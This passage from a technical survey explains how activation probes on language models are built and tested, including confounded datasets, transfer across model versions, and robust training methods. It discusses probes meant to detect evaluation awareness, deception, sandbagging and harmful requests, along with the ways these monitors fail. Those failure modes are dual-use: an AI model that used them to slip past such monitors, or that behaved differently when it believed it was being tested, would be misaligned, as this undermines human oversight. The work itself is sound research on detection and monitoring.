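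The scores may still need correcting for the new covariance, as in linear discriminant analysis. Leask and Al Moubayed found that simple transformations of this kind partly explain why some probes fail when moved from a base model to its fine-tuned version.

### Data requirements and checks

The methods differ in what a researcher has to run through the new model.

| Method | Texts needed from the new model | Old model needed for the move | Where researchers have tested it |
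|---|---|---|---|
| Apply unchanged | None | No | Models with a shared ancestor |
| Fitted map | Unlabelled texts | Yes, on the same texts | Updates of one model, and pairs within a family |
| Relative representations | The anchors, a few hundred | No | Different families |
| Weighted sum | The texts in the sum, as few as 10 | No | Base models and their fine-tuned versions |
| New probe | Labelled examples | No | Any model |

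Moving a probe to another model may not require labels, but measuring its AUROC there requires them. The old threshold can also stop working even if AUROC stays the same, as can happen on a new dataset.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested probes that detect harmful requests. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a later public version. In the worst of 18 tests, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by at most 0.006 in any test.

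The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of nine tests, most of which moved a probe from a base model to its chat version. It at least doubled in only two of nine later tests, most of which moved a probe between chat models, but these tests also used different data and input formats. The threshold can also fail by missing harmful prompts. When a probe was moved from version 0.1 of Mistral-7B-Instruct to version 0.2, the share of harmful prompts it detected fell from 74% to 37%, while its AUROC went from 0.978 to 0.973.

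Shire and Kim recommend checking the false-alarm rate directly. A researcher keeps the harmless prompts that set the original threshold, scores them on the new model, and uses the mean and standard deviation of the scores to estimate how many will exceed the threshold. Across all layers in the first nine tests, this check detected 92% of the cases where the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, compared with 2% for an AUROC-based rule built from Duan's criteria.

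Resetting the threshold on the stored prompts brought false alarms back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target on average. Maps fitted by ridge regression did not correct the false-alarm rate, which was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases, even though the ranking remained good. One likely reason is that a regression's predictions vary less than the values they predict, which changes how many scores pass a fixed threshold. A researcher who uses a fitted map should therefore reset the threshold afterwards.

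Estimating how many harmful prompts the moved probe will miss requires labelled harmful examples, not just harmless ones. It helps if the harmless ones include prompts that sound alarming, since the moved probe will probably still confuse these with harmful prompts. Training a new probe on some of these examples and testing both probes on the rest shows how much accuracy was lost in the move. If both probes confuse the same prompts, the training data is a more likely cause than the change of model.

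## Building datasets that separate the concept from its correlates

If a probe has learned a confound, the most direct repair is to change its training data so that the confound no longer predicts the label. This requires counterexamples, in which the confound would predict the wrong label. A crossed design includes every combination of the concept and the confound, usually in equal numbers. A minimal pair is two examples that differ in the concept and as little else as possible. Crossing removes only the confounds a researcher has thought of, but pairing also removes some others, because a property shared by both members of every pair can't predict which of them is positive.

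### From a definition to a test set

A researcher could build such a dataset as follows:

1. Define the concept precisely enough that two people would give the same example the same label, using only what the model sees.
2. List the other properties that could predict the label, such as topic, wording, layout, length, source, author, instructions and how probable the text is.
3. Choose the most important of these rivals to cross with the concept.
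4. For each topic, write a positive and a negative example with the same settings of those rivals.
5. Have someone who doesn't know the intended labels check them.
6. Match the length of the two examples, counted in the model's own tokens.
7. Split the data by topic, so that all versions of one topic stay on the same side.
8. Train a text-only baseline on that split. If it beats guessing, look for the words responsible.
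9. For each rival, hold out a test set in which it is anti-correlated with the label, so that a probe relying on it ranks the examples backwards.

A language model can help list the rivals. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) gave a language model unlabelled training examples and had it propose surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. They kept the patterns that predicted a label in two separate parts of the data. Then they had a model edit examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and measured whether a classifier's prediction changed. On MNLI, the language-inference dataset, a BERT classifier depended on nine of ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a similar model, on six. A pattern can therefore predict the label in the data without the classifier using it. The method can't find rivals that a line of code can't detect,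 such as sarcasm.

The two-feature model from earlier suggests first crossing the rivals with the largest $\rho b^2$, where $\rho$ is the rival's correlation with the label and $b$ is how far it moves the activations. When a rival's relation to the label reverses, it subtracts this amount from a difference-of-means probe's separation. The labels give $\rho$, and a few pairs in which only the rival changes give an estimate of $b$. If the concept itself contributes $a^2 = 1$, a rival with $\rho = 0.9$ and $b = 0.5$ subtracts only 0.23, while one with $\rho = 0.3$ and $b = 2$ subtracts 1.2, which is enough on its own to reverse the probe's ranking.

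Checking labels takes more than a single model. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) used language models from five companies to write about 250 sentence pairs for each of 17 concepts. The sentences in each pair match in topic and register, and a pair was kept only if every contributing model agreed on the label. A later label correction still removed a pair from one concept. Requiring agreement also discards borderline cases, so a probe never trains on them. Von Klinski and colleagues added a human review of their persona questions. The review and the rebalancing of yes and no answers together removed 144 of the 1,630 questions that a judge model had accepted.

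### A plan with 800 examples

Suppose the concept is truth and the rivals are polarity and format. Take 100 topics, in this case cities, and write eight versions of each. These are the versions for Paris:

| Truth | Polarity | Plain statement | Quiz answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Affirmative | Paris is in France. | Where is Paris? It is in France. |
| False | Affirmative | Paris is in Japan. | Where is Paris? It is in Japan. |
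| True | Negated | Paris is not in Japan. | Where is Paris? It is not in Japan. |
| False | Negated | Paris is not in France. | Where is Paris? It is not in France. |

The dataset has 2 × 2 × 2 × 100 = 800 examples, with 100 in each combination. Every word occurs equally often in true and false examples, so a baseline that counts single words can't beat guessing unless the dataset contains a mistake. The average length is also the same for both labels. A baseline that counts combinations of words could learn that a statement about Paris is false if it contains both "not" and "France". This wouldn't help it with new cities, as long as each country is the right answer for some cities and the wrong one for others.

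Each topic has eight versions, so using 60 topics for training, 20 for choosing the layer and 20 for testing gives 480, 160 and 160 examples. The test set is less informative than its size suggests, because versions of the same topic are not independent. An accuracy of 80% on 160 independent examples would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If the probe gets either all eight versions of a topic right or all eight wrong, there are only 20 independent results, and the standard error is about 9 points. Reducing it would require more topics, not more versions of the same ones.

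Full crossing quickly requires a large dataset, because each additional two-valued rival doubles the number of versions. With six rivals, each topic needs 128 versions, so 100 topics need 12,800 examples. A smaller dataset can use one true and one false example per topic, both with the same settings of all the rivals, chosen at random for each topic. This takes only 200 examples, however many rivals there are. No rival can correlate with the label, because each topic's settings occur once with "true" and once with "false". Random choice does leave a small accidental correlation, typically about 0.1 with 100 topics, between the label and features that combine truth with a rival, such as the polarity-dependent direction $t_P$. Using each setting for exactly half of the topics removes this correlation too, at least for features that combine truth with a single rival.

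Whether a few hundred examples are enough depends on the concept. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) cut the training set from 590 examples to 80. On Gemma-3-27B, probes for high-stakes situations and harmful replies lost a few hundredths of AUROC, while probes for instruction following lost up to 0.21. The concepts ranked in the same order by loss on three other models and with real examples in place of synthetic ones.

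### Correcting a dataset that already exists

Researchers often have a confounded dataset and want to add counterexamples instead of starting again. For example, a dataset might have 1,000 statements in which every true one is short and every false one is long. Making counterexamples a fraction $f$ of the enlarged dataset requires adding $1000f/(1-f)$ of them. The AUROCs use the earlier values $a = 1$, $b = 2$ and $\sigma = 1$, and are for test data in which true statements are long and false ones are short.

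| Counterexamples added | Share of all examples | Difference of means | Discriminant analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 160 | 14% | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| 333 | 25% | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| 600 | 37.5% | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.92 | 0.92 |

At the thresholds of 14% and 37.5% given earlier, the probe is only guessing, so a useful one needs considerably more counterexamples.

The thresholds also depend on the strength of the confound, which a researcher rarely knows exactly. For difference of means, the threshold is $(1 - a^2/b^2)/2$. Doubling the confound's strength raises it from 37.5% to 47%, and it approaches 50% as $b$ grows. For discriminant analysis, it levels off at about 19% when $a = \sigma = 1$. Adding as many counterexamples as there are original examples works for any strength. These figures assume unlimited data. With a few hundred examples, a logistic regression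 may just memorise the counterexamples, as Li and colleagues found.

Deleting examples that follow the pattern also balances a dataset, but if only 160 of 1,160 examples are counterexamples, it would leave just 320. *When More is Less* (2023) examined this trade-off for disease classifiers trained on data from two hospitals, where a patient's hospital can predict whether they have the disease. Giving both hospitals the same share of sick patients often helped the worst-classified group, but not always. The benefit was more consistent when the balanced and unbalanced datasets were the same size.

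### Edits that change the label

Counterexamples can also come from editing the existing data. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) had people change film reviews and language-inference examples just enough to flip the correct label, then added the edited versions to the training data, a method called counterfactual augmentation. Gardner and colleagues (2020) proposed contrast sets, which apply similar edits to test examples to check whether a classifier's answer changes when the correct answer does.

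A minimal edit changes a statement's label and leaves its other properties alone. If a short true statement becomes a short false one, a probe can't use length to tell them apart, nor can it use topic, source or any other property the edit preserved, even one nobody had listed. Crossing the label with a confound such as length also requires changing the confound while keeping the label, as when a short true statement becomes a long true one. This requires knowing the confound, but it can control for properties that label-flipping edits tend to introduce. For example, the easiest way to make a true statement false is to insert "not". A dataset of originals and such edits would teach a probe to detect negation, unless it also contained negated statements that are true.

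If the original examples are perfectly confounded, editing 60% of them produces the 600 counterexamples in the table, and editing all of them balances the dataset. The edits should go in both directions, because if editors only turn true statements into false ones, every edited text is false and any trace of editing becomes a new confound.

Language models now write many of these edits. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) describes a pipeline for text classifiers. The pipeline first finds the two-word phrases most closely tied to a label. A model then edits the premise of examples containing such a phrase so that a different label becomes correct, and several other models check the result.

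*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) applies the idea to linear probes that estimate how far a robot has progressed with its task. The probes read activations from a robot-control model that takes images and an instruction. To create counterfactuals, the researchers kept the moment the same, swapped in the instruction for another task, and recorded the activations. They first gave every counterfactual the same target value, but the probe could fit that target by shifting its overall output level, and its outputs for the two instructions barely differed. It worked better to penalize the probe whenever the two outputs at one moment were closer than a set margin, which grew from 0.5 at the start of the task to 2.5 at completion. Paired data therefore don't help much if the training method ignores the pairing. Because the penalty constrains only the difference between outputs,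 the scores have no fixed level, and anyone using the probe as a monitor would still need to calibrate a threshold.

### Four kinds of prompt for evaluation awareness

Devbunova's study, published in March 2026, is the clearest case of a crossed design changing a probe's behaviour. The first probe, described earlier, was trained on benchmark questions and chat messages and learned their layout. Devbunova then added the two missing combinations of layout and context and trained a second probe on all four. The table shows how many prompts of each kind each probe labelled as tests, at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B.

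| Layout | Context | Source | First probe | Second probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Test | MMLU, ARC and GSM8K questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversation | Test | First turns of dialogues from MuTual, a reasoning dataset | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Conversation | Ordinary use | First messages from ShareGPT, a collection of user chats | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Benchmark | Ordinary use | ShareGPT messages rewritten as questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

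For the last row, DeepSeek-V3 sorted the chat messages by the benchmark they suited and rewrote the suitable ones as multiple-choice questions or maths problems. The first probe labelled almost none of the messages as tests when they were rewritten in a formal tone with their layout unchanged, so it had relied on layout rather than formality. The results were similar at the other layers.

The result shows that the second probe no longer relies on layout alone. It doesn't establish Devbunova's conclusion that the probe learned the underlying concept, because each of the four groups still has its own source, and the probe was evaluated on a random 20% of the examples from those same sources. All the ordinary prompts come from ShareGPT and none of the test prompts do, so a probe could fit every label by detecting ShareGPT material, rewritten or not.

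The geometry makes this a serious possibility. If the activations from each source form a tight cluster in a space with thousands of dimensions, a linear probe can divide four such clusters into two pairs in any way, unless their centres lie in one plane. It could therefore also learn a meaningless grouping, with benchmark questions and ordinary chats on one side and the other two groups on the other. Training a probe on that grouping would be an easy control. If it were as accurate as the original probe, the fall from 94.5% to 7.2% would be weak evidence about whether the model represents being tested.

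The MuTual result is also suspicious because the second probe labelled 100% of the lines as tests. Each was the first line of a dialogue, without the rest of the dialogue or a question about it, so it contained hardly any evidence of a test. The rewritten chats have a similar problem, since they count as ordinary use because of their source, even if a reader couldn't tell them from exam questions. A probe that can tell them apart is probably using traces of the source or the rewriting.

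Devbunova tried both probes on new sources, 920 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, and neither probe labelled any of them as tests. Both collections exist to test models, so a probe meant to detect testing should arguably have flagged some. But many of the requests look like things a malicious user might really send, so "ordinary use" is a reasonable label for those.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) reused the dataset in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. They asked models directly whether each prompt was a test, and the best of 32 runs reached an AUROC of 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B, the model behind Devbunova's probes, scored 0.491. They also tested ten Gemma models using probes trained on separate contrast pairs. On these prompts, the probes scored between 0.63 and 0.75 at their best layers. Even these figures are optimistic, because the best layers were chosen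 by their scores on the test data. The models and measures differ from Devbunova's, but the results give no sign that the near-perfect separation survives when probes are trained on other data.

A stronger version of the study would also rewrite benchmark questions as chat messages, so that rewriting occurs under both labels, and test the probe on sources absent from training. Separating source from context completely requires the same request in both contexts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) comes closer, with 16 pairs of prompts that describe the model as talking to either a real user or an AI evaluator. Its probes separated user chats from MASK questions with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each of the six models, but fell below chance at several other layers. The test set doesn't control for source as the training pairs do, so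 a score above 0.7 could still come from differences between chats and MASK questions.

### What a language model adds when it rewrites

Devbunova's rewrites also show how an artifact can hide a confound. DeepSeek-V3 sometimes filled in an answer, although its instructions forbade that. With these answers included, the first probe labelled 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests. After Devbunova removed the answers, it labelled 94% to 95% as tests. Benchmark questions don't come with answers filled in, so the answers had made the rewrites look less like benchmarks, which hid how much the probe depended on layout.

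Rewriting changes length as well. *ARB* (2026), a dataset for testing detectors of AI-written text, reports that a model's rewrites of human texts have about 80% as many words as the originals, compared with 89% when the model rewrites its own text. Rewriting both classes with the same model can therefore create a difference in length if people wrote one class and a model wrote the other, so length matching has to come after rewriting.

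The style of the rewrites is harder to remove. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) measured 13 markers of style in personal narratives before and after rewriting. The markers moved in consistent directions, and the texts became more alike. The best method for matching rewrites to their originals by style failed for over 85% of them. This uniformity helps if both classes are rewritten the same way, because it removes differences between writers, but if only one class is rewritten, a probe can identify that class by its style.

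Further rewriting doesn't reliably help. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, trained simple word-based classifiers on texts about financial risk generated by seven models and on human paragraphs from company filings. After a model rewrote the generated texts in the style of human filings, accuracy at identifying the original generator fell from 98.7% to 29.0%, but the AUROC for separating generated from human text stayed above 0.9999. The generated texts were summaries and the human ones were extracts, so some of that separation comes from the kind of document rather than its author.

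Changing the model or the prompt doesn't remove the problem either. Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026) found this in *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, using a benchmark where a search model must find a version of a maths problem reworded by Google's Gemini. They trained a small search model on pairs that Alibaba's Qwen wrote with the benchmark's prompt, and it ranked the right problem first 62% of the time. The same model trained on pairs from an algebra program did so 17% of the time. Training on Qwen's rewrites under two unrelated prompts recovered 22 and 30 points of that 45-point gap, while training on problems machine-translated into another language and back recovered fewer than two. On real duplicates, problems that different countries had printed in different languages, the first model's lead over the algebra-trained model shrank to 10 points, and the untrained model beat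 both.

These were fine-tuned models, so the size of the effect may not apply to probes, but the lesson about testing still does. If language models write both the training and test sets, a high score may partly reflect the models' shared style, even when they come from different companies.

Synthetic text can be good training data. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports a mean AUROC above 0.91 on real-world datasets for probes trained only on synthetic conversations. When a model writes both classes, its style doesn't predict the label. However, the examples it generates can be too similar to each other. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), a human reviewer found that some model-generated spam messages were nearly the same, so researchers should remove near-duplicates before counting examples or splitting the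 data.

### Tests that reverse one rival at a time

An average over a crossed test set can hide a confound. In the two-feature model, a difference-of-means probe trained with 37.5% counterexamples has an AUROC of 0.82 on balanced data. That average combines 0.99 on examples where length agrees with truth, 0.50 on examples where it doesn't, and comparisons between the two groups. With the 800-example plan, you can test for reliance on negation by comparing the AUROC on the 80 true negated and false affirmative statements about the 20 test cities with the AUROC on the other 80. A larger difference means the probe relies more on polarity.

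These subsets have the same templates as the training data, so a probe may pass by learning the templates. Each important rival therefore also needs a test with different templates, and the researcher should verify that the rival's correlation with the label is reversed in that test. The three confounder tests by von Klinski and colleagues, described earlier, each contain 100 true and 100 false answers, except the compliance test, which contains 200 of each. For the likelihood test, they measured the model's probabilities and confirmed that the false answer was more likely in every case. A test for common belief could contrast popular misconceptions with facts that most people doubt.

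Changing both classes in the same way doesn't remove a confound between them. Nayan and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma-2-9B with questions that ask whether a prompt comes from testing or deployment. They then added fixed text to every prompt, such as a request to answer in a particular format. The model's own accuracy fell from 0.575 to as low as 0.338, but the probe's AUROC stayed above 0.98. They take this as evidence that the internal representation survives. The result shows that the probe still works with the added text, but any confound that separated the two classes before is still there.

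### Confounds that remain

Balancing a dataset cannot remove every confound without also removing the signal. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) illustrates this with four training phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs equally often with both labels, but a classifier can still memorise that "very good" is positive and then misclassify "not very good". Balancing pairs of words would fix that but leave confounds in combinations of three. If a dataset balanced every combination up to the length of its longest text, nothing in the text would predict the label.

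Some correlations are arguably worth keeping. People are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader who knows nothing else should assume the recipient is happy. A multiple-choice layout is likewise evidence that a prompt is a test. Whether the layout counts as a confound depends on the purpose of the probe. Someone studying what a model infers from a prompt might want to keep it, but someone comparing how models behave in tests and in ordinary use would want a probe that works without it.

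Minimal pairs don't remove two kinds of confound described earlier. One is a property that always changes with the concept, such as whether a statement is easy to verify online, which changes with truth in all 800 examples above. The other is a property that never varies in the dataset, such as the language of the statements. Tests for known confounds can miss both kinds.

An unexplained failure, such as that of the "Did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4, can reveal another property that the probe may be tracking instead of the concept. The researcher can read the examples the probe most confidently misranked, guess what they have in common, and write a few pairs that differ only in that property. If the scores change within pairs, the researcher adds the property to the list of possible confounds and varies it independently of the concept in the next version of the dataset. The new probe then needs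 a different dataset for its final test, because the one that exposed the failure has influenced the design.

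## Training methods for probes that must work on new data

Balancing a dataset requires counterexamples, which may be rare or expensive to collect. When researchers have only a few, they can change the training method so that the probe fits those few as well, not just the rest of the data.

Suppose we train a truth probe on 1,000 examples in which true statements are usually short and false ones are usually long. The error rates below are invented and apply to new examples from the same source as the training set.

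| Group | Training examples | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| True and short | 480 | 2% |
| False and long | 480 | 2% |
| True and long | 20 | 60% |
| False and short | 20 | 60% |

The average error is $0.96 \times 2\% + 0.04 \times 60\%$, or about 4.3%, while the worst-group error is 60%. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, and the two small groups make up only 4% of the examples.

### Giving the small groups more weight

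Reweighting makes each group count equally, whatever its size $n_g$. With $\ell_i(w)$ as the loss of probe $w$ on example $i$, the objective is

$$\min_w \sum_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell_i(w)$$

An example from a small group now counts 24 times as much as one from a large group, and length no longer correlates with truth. The method needs a group label for every example, and it magnifies the noise in the 20 examples. The next table shows the effect on a difference-of-means probe, using activations with 4,096 dimensions and equal, independent noise in each. Truth separates the class averages by 4 standard deviations, and length moves the activations twice as far as truth does.

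| Training data | AUROC on balanced data |
|---|---|
| 1,000 examples, unweighted | 0.69 |
| 1,000 examples, reweighted | 0.85 |
| 20 examples from each group | 0.78 |
| 250 examples from each group | 0.98 |

Reweighting removes the confound, but for estimating the probe direction the 1,000 examples are now worth only about 154 balanced ones.

Another problem is that logistic regression can memorise the 40 counterexamples. Their loss is then close to zero, so multiplying it by 24 has almost no effect. If the probe can separate the training data perfectly and there is no penalty on large probe weights, gradient descent converges to the same direction whatever the group weights are. Reweighting therefore needs a strong penalty or early stopping.

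Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group is currently doing worst:

$$\min_w \max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell_i(w)$$

Group DRO raises a group's weight while its loss is high and lowers it when other groups have higher losses. It needs group labels, and it stops working once the probe has memorised the training data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that Group DRO barely changed some classifiers that had already reached a very low training loss. Mislabelled examples cause a different failure, because the method keeps shifting weight towards them. If a third of one group's labels are wrong, for example, that group's loss stays high however good the probe is.

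*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists the worst-group accuracy of these methods on four image datasets.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | ColorMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1% | 62.6% | 82.6% | 30.9% |
| Resampling the groups equally | 77.7% | 87.4% | 85.6% | 72.2% |
| Group DRO | 78.6% | 89.0% | 85.6% | 73.1% |

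Simple resampling achieved most of the gain. This evidence is indirect for probes because it comes from training whole image networks, which can change their internal features as well as the final classifier, while a probe cannot change the activations it reads.

### When the small groups are empty

If the dataset has no long true statements and no short false ones, the labels "true" and "short" match on every example. A probe then has the same weighted loss at predicting either label, whatever weights a researcher assigns, so reweighting can't favour one over the other. Group DRO has the same limit because it can't compute the loss of an empty group.

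Reweighting the true and false statements doesn't change the direction found by difference of means, because true statements have the average activation $a\,u + b\,v$ and false ones have the opposite. Jayabahu's probes trained only on allies had this problem, since the true answer was always the prescribed one. Fixing it requires information from outside the objective, either new examples or an assumption about which feature is the confound.

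### Penalising differences between environments

Labelling the confound on every example may be impossible, for instance when nobody knows what it is. Invariance methods need only data divided into environments, which are parts of the data from different sources or periods. They assume that the concept predicts the label in the same way in every environment, while the confound's correlation with the label changes.

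Risk extrapolation penalises differences in loss. With $L_e$ as the average loss in environment $e$, it minimises

$$\sum_e L_e(w) + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}_e\big(L_e(w)\big)$$

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) asks for a predictor that no environment would want to adjust. For a probe on frozen activations, a simple version multiplies every score by a number $k$ and checks whether a slightly larger or smaller $k$ would reduce the loss in any environment:

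$$\sum_e \left[L_e(w) + \lambda\left(\frac{d}{dk}L_e(kw)\Big|_{k=1}\right)^2\right]$$

The two-feature model shows what the environments must provide. Let a probe's score be $p\,y + q\,s$ plus noise, where $y$ is truth, $s$ is length, and the noise has variance $N$. Its squared error in an environment with correlation $\rho_e$ is

$$L_e = (1-p)^2 + q^2 - 2(1-p)\,q\,\rho_e + N$$

The losses in two environments differ by $2(1-p)\,q\,(\rho_1-\rho_2)$, up to sign. If the correlations $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are equal, the difference is zero for every probe, however much it uses length. Splitting the 1,000 examples at random would give a correlation of about 0.92 in both halves, so the penalty would have almost no effect.

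Suppose instead that the examples come from two sources. The first supplies 300 short true and 300 long false statements, so the correlation between length and truth is 1. The second supplies the remaining 180 of each and all 40 counterexamples, so the correlation is 0.8. The risk extrapolation penalty is now zero only if $q = 0$ or $p = 1$. When $p = 1$, any use of length adds error, so a strong enough penalty produces a probe that ignores length.

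IRM can fail on the same data. With $a = 1$, $b = 2$ and activation noise of variance 0.1, both of these probes have an IRM penalty of exactly zero:

| Probe | $p$ | $q$ | Squared error, averaged over the sources | AUROC with the pattern reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth only | 0.91 | 0 | 0.091 | Above 0.999 |
| Truth and length | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.078 | 0.60 |

IRM chooses the second probe because its error is lower. If the second source had a correlation of 0.5, that probe's error would rise to 0.149 and IRM would choose the first probe. IRM therefore chooses the second probe only if the correlation changes substantially between environments.

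Risk extrapolation penalizes unequal losses across datasets, which is a weakness when some datasets are harder or have noisier labels than others. A good probe should have higher loss on those datasets, but the penalty pushes it to do worse on the easy data.

*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example in which neither low error nor equal error identifies the best classifier. The label depends on ten observed causes and a hidden bit. Feature $W$ almost always reveals the hidden bit in the two training domains but is random in the new domain. Feature $Z$ copies the label 90% of the time and copies $W$ otherwise.

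| Features used | Error, first training domain | Error, second training domain | Error, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten causes and $W$ | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Ten causes | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| $Z$ | 3% | 5% | 4% |

Ordinary training would produce the first of these three classifiers. Training with a strong penalty on differences in error would produce the second, which is stable but has five times the third's error rate in the new domain. Choosing the third requires knowing that the process behind $Z$ stays the same.

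Few studies have directly tested group-robust or invariant objectives on language-model activations. *SIFT* (2026) combines IRM with domain-adversarial training for a related problem, checking whether a model's written reasoning is faithful. Domain-adversarial training rewards features that can't be used to predict which environment an example came from. This is risky when environment and label coincide, because removing information about the environment also removes information about the label.

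### Retraining on a small balanced set

Last-layer retraining starts with a network trained on all the data, freezes everything except the final linear layer, and refits that layer on a small balanced set. Only this set needs group labels. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) explains that the method depends on the network having learned both the target feature and the spurious one. Retraining can change how the classifier weights these features, but it can't add one the network hasn't learned.

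A linear probe is already a final layer on a frozen network, so last-layer retraining amounts to training the probe on 20 examples from each group, as in the third row of the earlier AUROC table. The model's activations may contain the concept clearly, but 80 examples are too few to locate it precisely among thousands of dimensions. In the reproducibility study, Group DRO generally corrected classifiers better than last-layer retraining. Both methods had the same number of minority examples, but Group DRO could also use the rest of the training data.

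### Erasing a known confound before training

If researchers know the confound, they can remove its direction from the activations and train the probe on what remains. LEACE changes the activations as little as possible while making them linearly uncorrelated with the confound. Researchers must apply the same change to every new activation before running the deployed probe.

Fitting the eraser on the unbalanced data makes the probe score short statements too low. True statements tend to be shorter in that data, so even a score that measured only truth would correlate with length, and the probe has to penalize shortness to bring that correlation to zero. The table gives average scores, in standard deviations of the noise, for the two-feature model with $a = 1$, $b = 2$ and noise of variance 1.

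| Group | Probe that uses truth only | Probe trained after erasing length |
|---|---|---|
| True and short | 1 | 0.07 |
| False and long | −1 | −0.07 |
| True and long | 1 | 1.74 |
| False and short | −1 | −1.74 |

The new probe separates the rare groups well but barely separates the common ones. Weighting the four groups equally while fitting the eraser solves this, because length is then uncorrelated with truth. Another option is to estimate the length direction from other texts in which length and truth are unrelated. If a group is empty and no such texts exist, erasing length also erases truth, as in the reasoning-mode experiment described earlier.

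Erasure may also be incomplete on new data. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) notes that LEACE's guarantee covers only the averages and covariances it was fitted on, so a new classifier may still recover the confound from other documents. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) found that erasure helped more when the confound dominated the data. In summaries of Swiss court cases, for example, the direction of greatest variance separated German from French, and LEACE merged the two clusters. Both studies used document embeddings, vectors meant for searching and comparing texts, so they are indirect evidence about probes.

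Erasing a feature that isn't a confound can greatly reduce accuracy. Ravuru and Srivastava applied several corrections to a BERT classifier of film reviews, targeting eight word patterns that predicted the label but weren't used by the classifier. Erasing these patterns with LEACE lowered accuracy from 92.1% to 72.2% on the original dataset and from 79.0% to 62.8% on a set of tweets. Last-layer retraining lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points on the original dataset and raised it by about one point on one of the three new datasets. They ran each method only once, but the drop from LEACE is far larger than the other differences.

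### Choosing principal components that transfer

The most direct evidence on probes comes from experiments that restrict which directions they can use. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B with the role-play data described earlier. After removing ambiguous responses, they had 59 honest and 172 deceptive ones. They computed the top 100 principal components of the training activations, which are the directions of greatest variance, and asked which ones a probe should use to detect other kinds of deception.

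One approach, a greedy search, started with no components and repeatedly added whichever one most improved AUROC on labelled examples from the new dataset. The probe's weights still came only from role-play data. Another used no new data. GPT-5-mini read the training examples at both ends of each component, described the contrast between them and rated from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6, and Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 that scored 6 twice.

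| Probe | Labels from the new dataset | AUROC, insider-trading reports | AUROC, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play probe, all activations | None | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play probe, 19 components chosen by the judge | None | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-play probe, greedy search | To choose components | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| New probe, 100 components | To train the probe | 0.936 | 0.869 |

On a third dataset, where the model denies insider trading when questioned, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, so the dataset was of little use for comparing methods.

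The greedy search needed only 8 to 15 components on average. Using the same number of highest-variance components worked much worse on the two datasets in the table. Using the components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred about as well as using all the activations. The role-play data therefore contained enough information to weight a transferable set of components, but ordinary training didn't select that set.

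The judge's contribution is harder to assess because Yoo and Skapars didn't compare its 19 components with random sets of 19. They compared them with the 19 highest-variance components and with the 81 the judge rejected. Many of the components the greedy search chose had low variance, so avoiding the highest-variance components may explain part of the gain. The results also come from one model and one training dataset. In the five-model test described earlier, probes trained on role-play ranked sandbagging backwards, whereas here the ordinary probe scored 0.606, so the outcome seems to depend on details such as the layer and preprocessing.

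### Pooling datasets and mixing probes

Pooling is simpler than any of these methods. A researcher combines several datasets and minimises the average loss over all of them. Pooling needs no group labels and works when the datasets' confounds differ enough to cancel out. The probe can still rely on a confound that the datasets share, or on one from a dataset large enough to dominate the average.

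Ying and colleagues' joint truth probe did well on every dataset it was trained on, but datasets left out of training are harder. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied whether activations reveal the correctness of long answers. The separation between correct and incorrect answers weakened when the training pool left out the test dataset, and largely disappeared when the training data came from a different task. New linear probes trained separately on each dataset still worked.

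Changing the input to a probe trained on pooled datasets can help it work on new data. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) splits an answer's representation into a part that lines up with the question and a part perpendicular to it. The detectors were trained on three general-knowledge datasets and tested on biology questions. On all four models, using the perpendicular part raised AUROC by more than 10 points over the best detector that used the answer alone. The results come from a single random seed.

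A mixture of probes combines several probes so that a single direction doesn't have to fit every dataset. Azizian and colleagues tested a mixture of 16 small neural networks, with a trained gate that set the weight of each network. On a task left out of training, the mixture did no better than a single pooled linear probe. A gate can't make up for the lack of a suitable network for a new task, because it only weights the networks that training produced.

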